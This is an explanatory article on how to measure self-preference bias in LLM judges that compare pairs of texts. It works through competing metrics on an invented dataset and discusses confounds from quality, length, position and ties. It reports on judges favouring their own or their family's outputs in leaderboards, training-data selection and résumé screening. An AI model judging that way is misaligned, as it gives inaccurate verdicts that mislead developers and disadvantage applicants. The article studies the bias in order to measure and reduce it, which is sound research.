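# Measuring self-preference when language models judge pairs of texts

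## What it means for a model to prefer its own text

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text piece by piece, and people also use LLMs to evaluate text. An LLM judge is a model that is asked to rate texts or to pick the better of two. Sometimes the judge wrote one of the two itself. Self-preference is the extra support a judge gives a text because of the text's link to the judge, beyond what the text's quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a model that picks its own text may have written the better one.

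### How a pairwise comparison runs

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A judge can score a single answer, with or without a reference solution. In a pairwise comparison, it receives one question and two answers and must name the better one.

Their prompt has a fixed part and three slots. The fixed part contains instructions to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and disregard the answers' length and order. The slots hold the user's question, the answer of "Assistant A" and the answer of "Assistant B", with nothing to show who wrote which. The model writes a short explanation and then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie. Other researchers use simpler prompts, such as the one in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*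 (2026), which allows only the letter A or B, with no explanation and no tie.

The letter is not the only thing a researcher can record. An LLM writes in tokens (words or fragments of words), and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, take the probabilities of the two answer letters and compute

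$$\text{score}_A=\frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.60 and the letter B 0.20, the first text scores 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Researchers then repeat the comparison with the texts in the opposite order and average the two scores, because many judges favor one position regardless of which text is there. A text that scores 0.75 when shown first and 0.55 when shown second gets a final score of 0.65.

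### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards are the most visible use of pairwise judging. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's GDPval-AA v2.1 benchmark gives models 220 office-style knowledge tasks, and a panel of judges compares the resulting files in pairs. The benchmark converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess to give each player a single score. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier version in which a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, decided every win, loss and tie.

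Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, mention the selection of preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one labelled, for training further models. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, add self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own drafts, and the oversight of other AI systems. A biased judge can do more harm in these uses than on a leaderboard. Wataoka and colleagues warn that it may promote its own response styles, and a developer who trains on its verdicts would then build those styles into the next model.

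Document screening works the same way. An employer can use a model to judge which of two résumés is stronger, and one applicant may have drafted theirs with the same model. If the model prefers its own text, the other applicant has a worse chance of an interview.

### The first measurements

Zheng and colleagues also published the figures that started the discussion. They collected answers from six models to 80 questions and had both LLM judges and 58 human labellers compare them. To test for "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from social psychology for a judge favouring its own answers, they compared each model's win rate under each LLM judge with its win rate under the humans. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than under the humans, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

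Later papers often cite the figures without the original caveats. The paper concluded that it "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias", because the data were limited, the differences were small, and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled experiment looked difficult too, since it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. The models and percentages are now long out of date, but this kind of rewriting is still difficult.

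The same paper reported that, when ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. This is good evidence for LLM judges in general but only weak evidence against self-preference, because an agreement rate averages over all pairs, and the 15% of disagreements could be concentrated in the pairs that contain GPT-4's own answers.

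A ranking alone is weak evidence of self-preference. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), GPT-4 graded models' answers to a benchmark's questions and gave its own the highest score, 8.99 out of 10. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, also put GPT-4 first, so the human votes support its top score for itself. GPT-4 scored the related model GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above Claude-v1 (7.94 against 7.90), whereas the voters put Claude-v1 clearly ahead, by 1178 Elo points to 1130. This disagreement is not good evidence that GPT-4 favours a related model, because the voters asked their own questions rather than the benchmark's, and a gap of 0.04 points is too small to support a conclusion.

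Self-preference became a research subject of its own in 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own summaries because they can tell them apart from others. Wataoka and colleagues, in a paper first circulated that year, looked for an explanation in how predictable a text is to the judge. By December, the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) listed self-enhancement among the known biases and described remedies, the simplest of which is to avoid using the same model to both write and judge.

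The measurements did not yet justify this confidence. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) sort the earlier work into two groups. Some studies compared a judge's scores for its own texts with its scores for other models' texts, and so mixed bias with real differences in quality. Others compared a judge's scores for its own texts with a human's scores for the same texts, and so could mistake a generally lenient judge for a self-favouring one.

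### One rate, two explanations

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 200 questions and picks its own 146 times. Its self-selection rate, the share of pairs in which it picks its own text, is 73%.

A judge might pick its own answers in 73% of pairs even though the two sets of answers are equally good. An unbiased judge would then have picked its own about 50% of the time, so the other 23 percentage points are bias. Or the judge's answers may really be better on 73% of the questions, and its verdicts are correct. The 73% rate fits both explanations, and collecting 20,000 pairs instead of 200 would measure it more precisely without showing which one is right. Even a rate of 100% wouldn't by itself prove bias if the other model is weak enough.

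Quality is a confound when measuring how authorship affects a judge's verdict. It varies with authorship, because some models write better than others, and it separately affects the verdict, because the judge's job is to assess quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o judging its answers against those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a high self-selection rate could be due to either authorship or quality.

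Much of a judge's raw rate of picking its own text reflects its ability at the task. Chen and colleagues had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of the same seven models, on tasks with checkable solutions. Judges that were better at the task picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in factual knowledge and 0.77 in programming.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose sets of story elements from a common pool and then rated everyone's sets on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and the others' 3.79, the largest gap of the ten, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose ratings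 barely varied. The average advantage for a judge's own sets was then 0.003 points. With those two judges included it was 0.181, so the exclusion matters. However, a further analysis of all ten judges, which let the effect differ from judge to judge, also found no significant self-preference. Because the judges rated selections from a fixed list and not prose they had written, the study could not have detected a bias towards their own prose.

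Differences in text quality can hide self-preference as easily as they can mimic it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues simulate a judge whose rating equals 0.8 times the true quality, plus 0.25 if the text is its own. For two texts of quality 0.5, it gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other. But if the judge's own texts were worse by about 0.31, the bonus would cancel the deficit (0.8 × 0.31 ≈ 0.25), and the judge would look fair because its average ratings for its own texts and the others would match.

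Self-preference sometimes remains after researchers account for quality. The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers that included their own, then compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank the other models gave it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average, with individual models ranging from 0.32 to 2.94. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cannot explain the difference. However, the comparison still relies on other models' opinions, so a model would look biased if the other models all undervalued its answer.

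### Log-odds

Splitting a rate such as 73% into a part for quality and a part for bias calls for a scale on which the parts add up. Percentages serve badly, because they run out of room: a push that moves a judge from 50% to 60% cannot move it from 95% to 105%. Researchers therefore use log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

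$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even chance has log-odds of 0, and chances below one half have negative log-odds. For 73%, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the log-odds are 0.99. Suppose that human readers preferred the judge's answers in 60% of the pairs, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and that an unbiased judge would have matched them. The difference between the two log-odds, 0.59 if calculated before rounding, may be self-preference. Adding 0.59 to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds by about 1.8, so a bias of this size would multiply the judge's odds of preferring its own answer by 1.8.

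Published coefficients can be read the same way. Awuni and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.270 when the judge and the text come from the same model family, which multiplies the text's odds of winning by 1.31. This raises a 50% chance of winning to about 57%, but a 90% chance to only about 92%.

### Own text, family text and machine text

A judge that picks its own answer may have a broader preference, either for text from its model family, meaning models that one developer builds along similar lines and releases under one name, or for machine text over human text. The table shows which text GPT-4o would favour as the judge under each preference if the texts were equal in quality. A model's own text counts as part of its family's.

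| Pair before the judge | Preference for own text | Preference for family text | Preference for machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | neither | neither |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | neither |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | neither | GPT-3.5 Turbo | neither |
| GPT-4o and a human | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human | neither | neither | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

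A judge's "own" text is text written by the same underlying model. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in this empirical sense and do not claim that a model has any notion of itself. Chen and colleagues note that one could define self-preference more broadly, as a preference for texts similar to one's own, and that text from a sibling model might then qualify.

A judge can favour text from other models in its family without favouring its own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated the two biases separately, using human ratings to measure quality. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias towards their own texts, but both scored texts from other Claude models too high. The GPT judges favoured both their own texts and those of other GPT models. The Llama and Mistral judges did not favour texts from other models in their families, and Llama 3 8B scored its own texts too low.

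Awuni and colleagues excluded the judge's own text and tested only whether judges favored other texts from their own model family. They found a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in all four families tested. The quality confound was just as strong here. The obvious statistic, a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others, had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' ability. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased (0.160) and the weaker Yi not at all (−0.004). When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's texts, both families scored 0.076.

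Preference for machine text is most easily confused with self-preference when the rival text is human-written. A judge that favours fluent machine prose from any source will repeatedly pick its own text over a person's, even if it doesn't favour its own text over other models'. The judges tested by Panickssery and colleagues preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written, a result that fits a preference for machine text, self-preference and better summaries equally well. The last row of the table describes a test that pairs another developer's text with the human one. If the judge picks that text as often as it picked its own, and the two machine texts are equally good, it prefers machine text in general rather than its own.

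## Deciding which quantity to estimate

Researchers who agree on what counts as a judge's own text still use "self-preference" to mean different things. Most published figures are one of five quantities or a close variant. The same verdicts can give a large value for one quantity and a value near zero for another, so it helps to calculate all five on a single invented dataset.

### A dataset of 1,000 pairs

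Suppose a judge must choose between its own answer and another model's on each of 1,000 questions. An outside label, a verdict on quality that does not come from the judge, identifies the better answer to each question. Assume for now that the label is always right.

| | Judge picks its own text | Judge picks the rival's text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text is better | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Own text is worse | 160 | 240 | 400 |
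| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The self-selection rate is 73%, as in the earlier example, but here the label also gives the true win rate of the judge's texts, 60%. The judge is right in 810 pairs.

To estimate the last of the five quantities, the researcher needs extra verdicts. In the 400 pairs where the judge's text is worse than the rival's, the researcher replaces the judge's text with a third model's text that is also worse than the rival's. The judge picks this matched substitute over the rival's text in 140 of these pairs, or 35%.

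In the formulas below, C is 1 when the judge chooses its own text and 0 when it chooses the rival's. Q is 1 when the judge's own text is better and 0 when it is worse. A vertical bar means "given that", so P(C=1 | Q=0) is the probability that the judge chooses its own text given that that text is worse.

### Five quantities under one name

The statistical-parity gap is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own text minus the share in which it picks the other:

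$$P(C=1)-P(C=0)=0.73-0.27=0.46$$

One measure of self-preference is the rate at which a judge picks its own text minus the rate at which it picks the other text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) uses this gap to study résumé screening. The measure comes from research on fairness in automated decisions, where it can compare the rates at which a program accepts men and women. When the judge has to pick one of two texts, the gap is always twice the self-selection rate minus one, so a published gap of 0.46 is the same result as a self-selection rate of 73%.

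Equal acceptance rates are a sensible standard only if group membership is unrelated to merit, but authorship is often related to the quality of a text. Xu and colleagues come closer to meeting this condition than most, because both résumés in each of their pairs describe the same person. They warn that quality can still differ, since a model may word the same facts more clearly.

The equal-opportunity gap takes merit into account. It is the judge's rate of picking its own text when that text is better, minus its rate of picking the other text when the other is better:

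$$P(C=1\mid Q=1)-P(C=0\mid Q=0)=\frac{570}{600}-\frac{240}{400}=0.95-0.60=0.35$$

Wataoka and colleagues proposed this measure for LLM judges, with human votes as the label. It rests on the principle that a qualified applicant should have the same chance of acceptance whichever group they belong to. The gap is also the difference between two error rates. The judge wrongly rejects the rival's better text 40% of the time and its own better text 5% of the time, and 0.40 − 0.05 is again 0.35. An inaccurate judge can therefore have a gap of zero if it wrongly rejects its own better texts and the rival's at the same rate.

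Other researchers define bias as the self-selection rate minus the true win rate:

$$P(C=1)-P(Q=1)=0.73-0.60=0.13$$

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition. *Beyond the Surface* calls the same difference the "DBG score" and takes the true win rate from the combined verdicts of three other models. The DBG score and the parity gap can have opposite signs. In one of that paper's comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answers in 52.3% of pairs, a parity gap of about +0.05, but the three other models picked them in 54.5%, so the DBG score was −0.02.

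The harmful rate uses only the pairs that the judge's text should have lost:

$$P(C=1\mid Q=0)=\frac{160}{400}=0.40$$

Chen and colleagues call this "harmful self-preference propensity", and Roytburg and colleagues call it "illegitimate self-preference". Despite these names, the formula alone does not show that a judge favours its own answers. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, and would then pick wrong answers regardless of who wrote them.

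The excess over a matched substitute deals with that possibility. Writing C* for the judge's choice when the substitute takes the place of its own text, the formula is

$$P(C=1\mid Q=0)-P(C^{*}=1\mid Q=0)=0.40-0.35=0.05$$

In this example, the judge is nearly as likely to pick another model's inferior text as its own. Roytburg and colleagues count only the difference as self-preference, which excludes most of the harmful rate.

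### How two kinds of error cancel

Bias and the harmful rate are linked by a formula that Roytburg and colleagues use to argue for concentrating on the harmful rate. Let Acc be the true win rate of the judge's texts, here 0.60. (The abbreviation stands for accuracy at the task, not accuracy as a judge.) Let the legitimate rate be the judge's rate of picking its own text when that text is better, here 0.95. Every choice of its own text falls into one of two groups, so

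$$\text{self-selection rate}=\text{Acc}\cdot\text{legitimate rate}+(1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{harmful rate}$$

Subtracting Acc from both sides gives

$$\text{bias}=(1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{harmful rate}-\text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{legitimate rate})$$

With the invented numbers, this is 0.40 × 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.05, or 0.16 − 0.03 = 0.13. The first term means that in 1,000 comparisons, the judge's own texts get 160 wins that should have been losses. The second means that they also get 30 losses that should have been wins. Bias is only the difference between these two terms, so it doesn't show how large either one is.

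Suppose a second judge makes the same 160 mistakes in its own favour but also rejects its own text in 160 of the 600 pairs where that text is better. It picks its own text 600 times, as often as it should, so its bias is zero. Yet 320 of its 1,000 verdicts are wrong, against 190 for the first judge. The table compares these two judges with a third that tosses a coin, assuming that the second judge, like the first, picks the substitute in 35% of cases.

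| Quantity | First judge | Judge with balanced errors | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Bias | 0.13 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Harmful rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Excess over substitute | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The coin toss has the highest harmful rate of the three, although a coin cannot favour anyone. Its bias is −0.10, because it picks the judge's texts half the time when they deserve to win 60%. If those texts deserved to win only 40%, the same coin would have a bias of +0.10. A model that judges at random will therefore look self-favouring on the bias measure if its texts deserve to win less than half the time, and self-critical if they deserve to win more than half.

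The balanced judge has an equal-opportunity gap of 0.13 even though its bias is zero, because 160 mistakes are a larger share of 400 pairs than of 600. Both measures use the same error rates, but bias weights them by how often each kind of pair occurs. If the judge's texts were better in half the pairs, bias would be half the equal-opportunity gap.

### Choosing a quantity to fit the question

Someone who runs a leaderboard needs to know how much the judging inflates the score of the judge's own model, and bias measures this directly. In the invented data, the judge's model wins 73% of its comparisons when it should win 60%. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, this raises its lead over the rival from 70 points to 173. The effect on the leaderboard is the same whether the judge favoured its own style or misunderstood the questions. Errors that cancel don't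 change the average score, but they would matter to anyone who used the individual verdicts as training data.

Bias cannot show whether authorship causes the judge's choices. The excess over a matched substitute comes closest, because it changes the author while keeping the question, the rival's text and the outside label the same. The judge's own text had 160 undeserved wins, and another model's text would be expected to have 140, which leaves about 20 to attribute to authorship.

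That estimate depends on the substitute being a fair match. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that their matching guarantees only that both texts are worse than the rival's, not that they are worse by the same amount. The excess also misses part of the effect of self-preference because it is measured only in the losing pairs. Self-preference would sometimes lead the judge to pick its own text when that text is better but the judge would otherwise have rejected it. The harmful rate leaves out those verdicts because they are correct, even though authorship would have caused them.

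The number that matters to an applicant depends on what the applicant already knows. Suppose the texts are résumés, and in every pair one applicant used the judge's model while the other wrote without help. An unaided applicant with the better résumé loses 40% of the time, which is the harmful rate. An applicant who used the model and has the better résumé loses 5% of the time. The difference of 35 percentage points, called the equal-opportunity gap, is the natural measure of unfairness between the two. These rates are averages, and an applicant whose résumé is only slightly better presumably faces a higher risk of losing than one whose résumé is far better.

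Before writing a résumé, an applicant does not know whether a model-written version will be better than a human-written one. The self-selection rate is more useful for deciding whether to use the judge's model. The model-written résumé wins 73% of the time, through some mixture of better writing and favouritism. None of these figures gives the chance of reaching a shortlist, because an employer who fills several places from a large pool is not choosing between two résumés. Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists to estimate that chance.

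### Why published figures do not form one ranking

Ranking judges by self-preference scores from different papers is unreliable. The five values above range from 0.05 to 0.46 for one judge because they use different definitions. Scores also depend on the rival, so the ranking would be unreliable even if every paper used the same definition.

The first judge's bias depends on its rival, even when its behaviour stays the same. Suppose it always picks its own text in 95% of the pairs where that text is better and 40% of those where it is worse. Against a strong rival that it beats on only 20% of questions, it picks its own text 51% of the time, so its bias is 0.31. Against a weak rival that it beats on 90% of questions, it picks its own text 89.5% of the time, so its bias is −0.005. The equal-opportunity gap is 0.35 in both cases.

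In practice, the error rates would change with the rival too, because a large quality gap is easier to see. *Beyond the Surface* describes this with a simple model in which the judge's log-odds of choosing its own text are the quality gap plus a fixed bonus for authorship. For a small bonus b, the shift in the self-selection rate is roughly

$$p(1-p)\cdot b$$

where p is the chance that an unbiased judge would pick the text. This factor is 0.25 when the texts are equally good and only 0.0475 when p is 0.95. A bonus of 0.59 in log-odds, the size in the earlier example, would raise the judge's rate from 50% to 64% against an equal rival but from 95% to just 97% against a weak one. Comparisons across papers lack the safeguard of a common set of rivals, which Chen and colleagues used.

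Papers also use the same name for different formulas. Xu and colleagues define the equal-opportunity gap as above, but they mostly estimate it from a regression that controls for features of the text. They convert the regression's coefficient for authorship into the chance that the judge picks its own text over an equally good one, minus the chance that it picks the other. On the invented data, the judge's odds of picking its own text are 19 to 1 when it is better and 2 to 3 when it is worse. A regression that controls for the correct quality label would put the odds for equally good texts midway between these on the log-odds scale, at about 3.6 to 1. The judge would then pick its own text 78% of the time and the other text 22% of the time, a gap of 0.56, compared with 0.35 from the direct calculation.

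The word "legitimate" is similarly ambiguous. Chen and colleagues define the "legitimate self-preference ratio" as the share of the judge's choices of its own text that are correct, which here is 570 out of 730, or 0.78. The legitimate rate in the decomposition is 570 out of 600, or 0.95, so using the published ratio there would give the wrong answer.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* also reports an excess over a baseline, but it uses pairs of roughly equal quality rather than pairs that the judge's text should lose. A choice counts only if the judge picks the same text in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own texts at a rate of 0.741, and subtracting the baseline of 0.434 gives a score of 0.307. The baseline comes from pairs of other models' texts. By the paper's definition, each pair enters twice, once with each text as the target, so the baseline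 equals half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. The baseline corrects for verdicts that change with the order. The researchers intended it to remove the judge's preference for a particular style, but it cannot, because each text is the target once, whichever one the judge favours.

Even within a single study, the ranking of judges by bias can change with the quantity estimated. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Terra had the second-largest bias of eight judges when the researchers compared ranks, but the lowest when they compared scores, marking its own answers 0.75 points below the others' average on a five-point scale. Unlike ranks, scores depend on how strict a judge is. Roytburg and colleagues found a similar reversal on programming tasks. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest harmful rate of their 11 judges, 50.1%, but an excess of −0.4 percentage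 points over the substitutes. Qwen2.5-72B had a harmful rate of 25.8% and the largest excess, 10.3 points.

Publishing the four counts in the first table would solve part of the problem, because readers could then calculate every quantity except the excess. Wataoka and colleagues publish these counts for GPT-4. Human voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 chose its own answer in 1,852 of them and the other answer in 108. Voters preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 chose its own in 160 of them. The researchers report an equal-opportunity gap of 0.52, the largest among the eight judges they tested. The same counts give a parity gap of 0.80, a harmful rate of 0.58 and a bias of only 0.02, because the 108 undeserved losses cancel most of the 160 undeserved wins.

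## Building the pairs and collecting the verdicts

Counts like these depend on decisions the researcher makes before the judge sees any text. In a careless design, differences in length, labelling or position can affect the counts in ways that look the same as self-preference.

### Choosing the texts and the opponents

Both texts in a pair should respond to the same prompt and, if possible, draw on the same source. Panickssery and colleagues had every model summarise the same news articles, 1,000 from each of two collections, so no author had an easier subject. They standardised the punctuation and initial capitals to match the human-written summaries, and did not tell the judge where the competing summary came from.

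When both texts summarize the same article, they can also differ less in information than two answers to an open question, where one model may be able to supply more facts. One summary may still miss the article's main point, but the quality gap is usually smaller.

Some researchers may also want to strip out headings, bullet points and bold type, but if a judge favours its own text partly because of its usual layout, this removes part of the effect under study.

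The labels given to the texts can also sway a judge. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. One of the judges, Claude-v1, favoured the first answer in 75% of the pairs. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, it favoured the first answer in 11% and the second in 29%. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Showing each pair in both orders balances both effects, because the name stays with the position and not with the text.

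With only one opponent, a high self-selection rate may reflect the judge's bias against that opponent's style. Using several opponents reduces this risk. Chen and colleagues used seven, ranging from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. However, the amount of evidence does not grow in proportion to the number of opponents. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, LongCat-Flash-Chat judged its own answers in 1,311 pairs, but these came from only 100 questions. One unusually good answer could therefore win against many opponents, so the researchers accounted for the grouping by question when they calculated confidence intervals.

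### Matching length

A judge that prefers long texts will often pick its own if it tends to write long ones, even if authorship has no effect on its verdicts. Zheng and colleagues tested for a preference for length with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded copy before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

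Newer judges may be less biased toward longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. They used a single prompt and do not claim that the bias has disappeared. A simple correlation also does not control for quality, so it could miss a preference for length if the longer answers were often worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a strong length preference in cheap judges and none in frontier ones. The two studies' results differ for cheap judges, so it is safer to test each judge, for example with padded lists.

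A researcher can match the lengths of the two texts by asking every author for the same number of words, or by generating several drafts and pairing those of similar length. A word limit can create a quality gap, because a model that normally writes 400 words may do badly at 150. Pairing similar drafts leaves the writing natural but favours questions on which both models write similar amounts. Cutting the longer text is worse than either method because it damages only one text in the pair. Researchers can also adjust for length in a regression, but they have to assume how length affects the verdict.

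### Letters, probabilities and ties

A verdict of A or B shows which text won but not by how much. Token probabilities show the margin, but Norman and colleagues found that most providers in their study do not make them available. Researchers who record only the letter usually use a temperature of 0, the setting that minimizes randomness in the model's output. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated verdicts agreed more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

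The researcher must also decide whether to allow ties. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) includes a "no preference" option because a forced choice between two equally correct or equally incorrect answers adds noise. Forced choices also hide how many pairs are ties, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove in *BayesJudge* (2026). A judge that picks its own text 60% of the time may prefer one text in every pair, or it may have no preference in half of the pairs, choose at random in those, and pick its own text in 70% of the rest.

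Judges differ greatly in how often they use a tie option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 declared a tie in 3.9% of 7,000 pairs. Awuni and colleagues tried Falcon 40B as a judge and found a tie rate of 88.5%, compared with an average of 3.4% for the four families they kept. They dropped Falcon under criteria they had set before calculating any preference scores. Its score would have depended mainly on how they counted ties.

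Forced choice helps measure self-preference because the judge must pick a text even when the two are nearly equal. A small bias has the most effect on such pairs, and a judge with a tie option may call them ties.

### How much order matters

An order reversal occurs when a judge names a different winner after the researcher swaps the two texts. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the median reversal rate among 16 judges was 9% on the MT-Bench questions and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Rates can be much higher on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) gives 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one collection and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on another.

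Reversals are most common when the texts are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had models compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same winner in both orders for 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. In self-preference research, pairing texts of equal quality therefore guards well against the quality confound but makes order effects worse.

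The favoured position can also change with the task. When swapping the order of the school texts changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had chosen whichever text came first in 97% of cases. On student essays, it did so in 3% of such cases. A correction for position bias estimated on one task may therefore make the results worse on another.

Repeating a comparison with the texts in the same order won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first text would give the same verdict every time. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet one of the two positions won about 69% of the time.

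### Random order or both orders

Zheng and colleagues describe two remedies. A researcher can show each pair once in a random order, or show it in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. Let *a* be the probability that a judge picks its own text when that text comes first, and *b* the probability when it comes second. With a random order, the expected self-selection rate is (*a* + *b*)/2. Showing both orders and giving each text half a point for a tie yields the same expected rate.

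The second order doubles the number of queries, but it balances every pair exactly and shows which verdicts depend on position. Zhang and colleagues show that it can also separate a preference for the content from a preference for the position. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-odds of picking the text when it comes first and second, then

$$\text{content preference}=\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{2},\qquad \text{position preference}=\frac{\ell_1-\ell_2}{2}$$

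This assumes that position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose a judge picks its own text with probability 0.90 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39, so the content preference is 0.41 and the position preference is 1.79. Without the position effect, the judge would pick its own text 60% of the time. The average of the two probabilities is only 55%, so both remedies understate the preference for the content.

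### A test for position-following

Some reversals may be random noise. Awuni and colleagues derived a test for whether noise alone could explain a judge's reversal rate. A reversal happens when the judge picks its own text in the first order but not in the second, or in the second but not in the first. If the two verdicts are independent, the probability is

$$R=a(1-b)+(1-a)b$$

If position has no influence, the judge picks its own text with the same probability *p* in both orders, so *a* = *b* = *p* and

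$$R_{\text{noise}}=2p(1-p)$$

This is highest when *p* is 0.5, where it equals 0.5. Averaging over pairs with different values of *p* cannot raise it above 0.5, so noise about content cannot produce a true reversal rate above 50%.

Now suppose that the judge ignores the content and picks the first text with probability *q*. Its own text then wins with probability *q* when it comes first and 1 − *q* when it comes second, which gives

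$$R_{\text{position}}=q^2+(1-q)^2$$

This is above 50% unless *q* is exactly 0.5, and it approaches 100% as the judge comes to pick the same position every time.

Awuni and colleagues found reversals in 55.4% of pairs overall. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. If Gemma followed position alone, a rate of 78.8% would mean that it picked the first text either about 88% or about 12% of the time. The researchers rejected the lower figure because the first text won 77.8% of all comparisons across the four families. Gemma's own rate of picking the first text would have been better evidence, because the favoured position can differ between judges.

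Yi's result is much less certain. Yi judged 1,164 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about three percentage points around 53.4% if all the pairs were independent. The actual margin is wider because each question supplies six pairs, so they are not independent.

A judge may be following position even if swapping the order reverses its verdict in fewer than half of pairs. For example, a judge that picks its own text 95% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second reverses its verdict in 45.5% of pairs, although the order changes how often it picks its own text by 40 percentage points. A more sensitive check is to compare the reversal rate with how often the judge changes its verdict when given the identical query again. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge edited images, qwen3.5 changed its verdict in 60.9% of pairs when the researchers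 swapped the order and in 10.5% when they repeated the identical query.

### The cost of calling reversals ties

Suppose a judge picks its own text in both orders in 300 of 1,000 pairs, picks the other text in both orders in 200, and changes its choice when the order changes in the remaining 500. Its self-selection rate depends on how the researcher treats those 500 pairs.

| Treatment of reversed pairs | Self-selection rate |
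|---|---|
| Give each text half a point | 55% |
| Choose the winner at random | 55% on average |
| Count only wins in both orders, out of all pairs | 30% |
| Discard reversed pairs | 60% |

Awuni and colleagues give half a point, while *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* picks the winner at random, which adds noise without changing the average. Chen and colleagues record a tie if the two verdicts name different winners. If only one verdict is a tie, they keep the other. They do not count a tie as a choice of the judge's own text, so their rule gives 30% here.

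*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* also counts a win only when the judge picks the same text in both orders. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own text this way in 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline for other models' texts was also 0.7%. Its bias score of almost zero is weak evidence about its fairness, because it hardly ever picked the same text twice.

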